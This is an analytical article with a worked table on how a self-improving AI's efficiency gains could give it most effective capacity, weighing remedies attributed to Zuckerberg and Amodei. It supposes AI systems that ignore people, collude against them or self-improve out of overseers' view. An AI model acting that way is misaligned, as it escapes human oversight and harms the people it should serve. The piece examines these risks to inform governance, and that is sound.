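Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which a self-improving AI has 5 and people's agents have 95. If the AI becomes 100 times more efficient and the agents don't improve, its 5 units do the work of 500. It then has 500 of 595 units of effective capacity, or 84 per cent. The table gives its share for other starting points.

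| AI's share of compute | Effective share if 10 times as efficient | If 100 times | If 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Zuckerberg's main remedy is for people to direct the "significant majority" of intelligence. In September he announced that Meta had committed the significant majority of its *compute* to serving people. The two differ once some compute is far more efficient than the rest. In the example, people direct 95 per cent of the compute but only 16 per cent of the effective capacity. To keep three quarters of the effective capacity, they would have to limit the AI to about a third of 1 per cent of the compute. By Zuckerberg's own argument, a laboratory that did this would lose to a less cautious competitor.

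The calculation assumes that only the AI uses its discoveries. If the laboratory applied them to everyone's agents, all 100 units would become 100 times more efficient and the AI's share would fall back to 5 per cent. So how fast improvements spread matters more than how much compute people start with. If the AI became ten times more efficient every month and everyone else's agents were two months behind, the AI would always be 100 times more efficient than they were.

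Effective capacity differs from power, because an AI with 84 per cent of that capacity would still need factories, money or people's cooperation to act on the world. Zuckerberg's gain of 100 times is also a theoretical example, not a forecast. If the AI remained obedient, the laboratory directing it would hold the power.

Zuckerberg also hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems check one another. Suppose four laboratories each give 5 units to a self-improving AI, and all four systems become 100 times more efficient. Each system then has 500 units, and people have the remaining 80. Each has about 24 per cent of the total, so none dominates the others, but people's share has fallen to under 4 per cent. The four might restrain one another and still ignore people, or cooperate in ways that harm people. Zuckerberg doubts that anyone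 can rely on the benevolence of a superintelligence that people don't direct.

Meta has also given its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. This limits Zuckerberg's authority over releases. But a system could improve itself inside Meta for months without a release for the directors to review, and a founder who controls a company can usually replace its directors.

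Amodei instead proposes a legal speed limit on self-improvement, which would reduce the lead itself. If the AI could only double its efficiency each month and everyone else was still two months behind, it would be 4 times as efficient as the others instead of 100 times, and its 5 units of compute would give it 17 per cent of effective capacity. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

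Inspectors enforcing such a limit would need access to every leading laboratory, including those in China, and would have to measure a kind of progress that a company could easily hide. Governments would also gain great power over AI, which Zuckerberg fears almost as much as a monopoly. Ordinary people would share that power only if their governments still had to answer to them.
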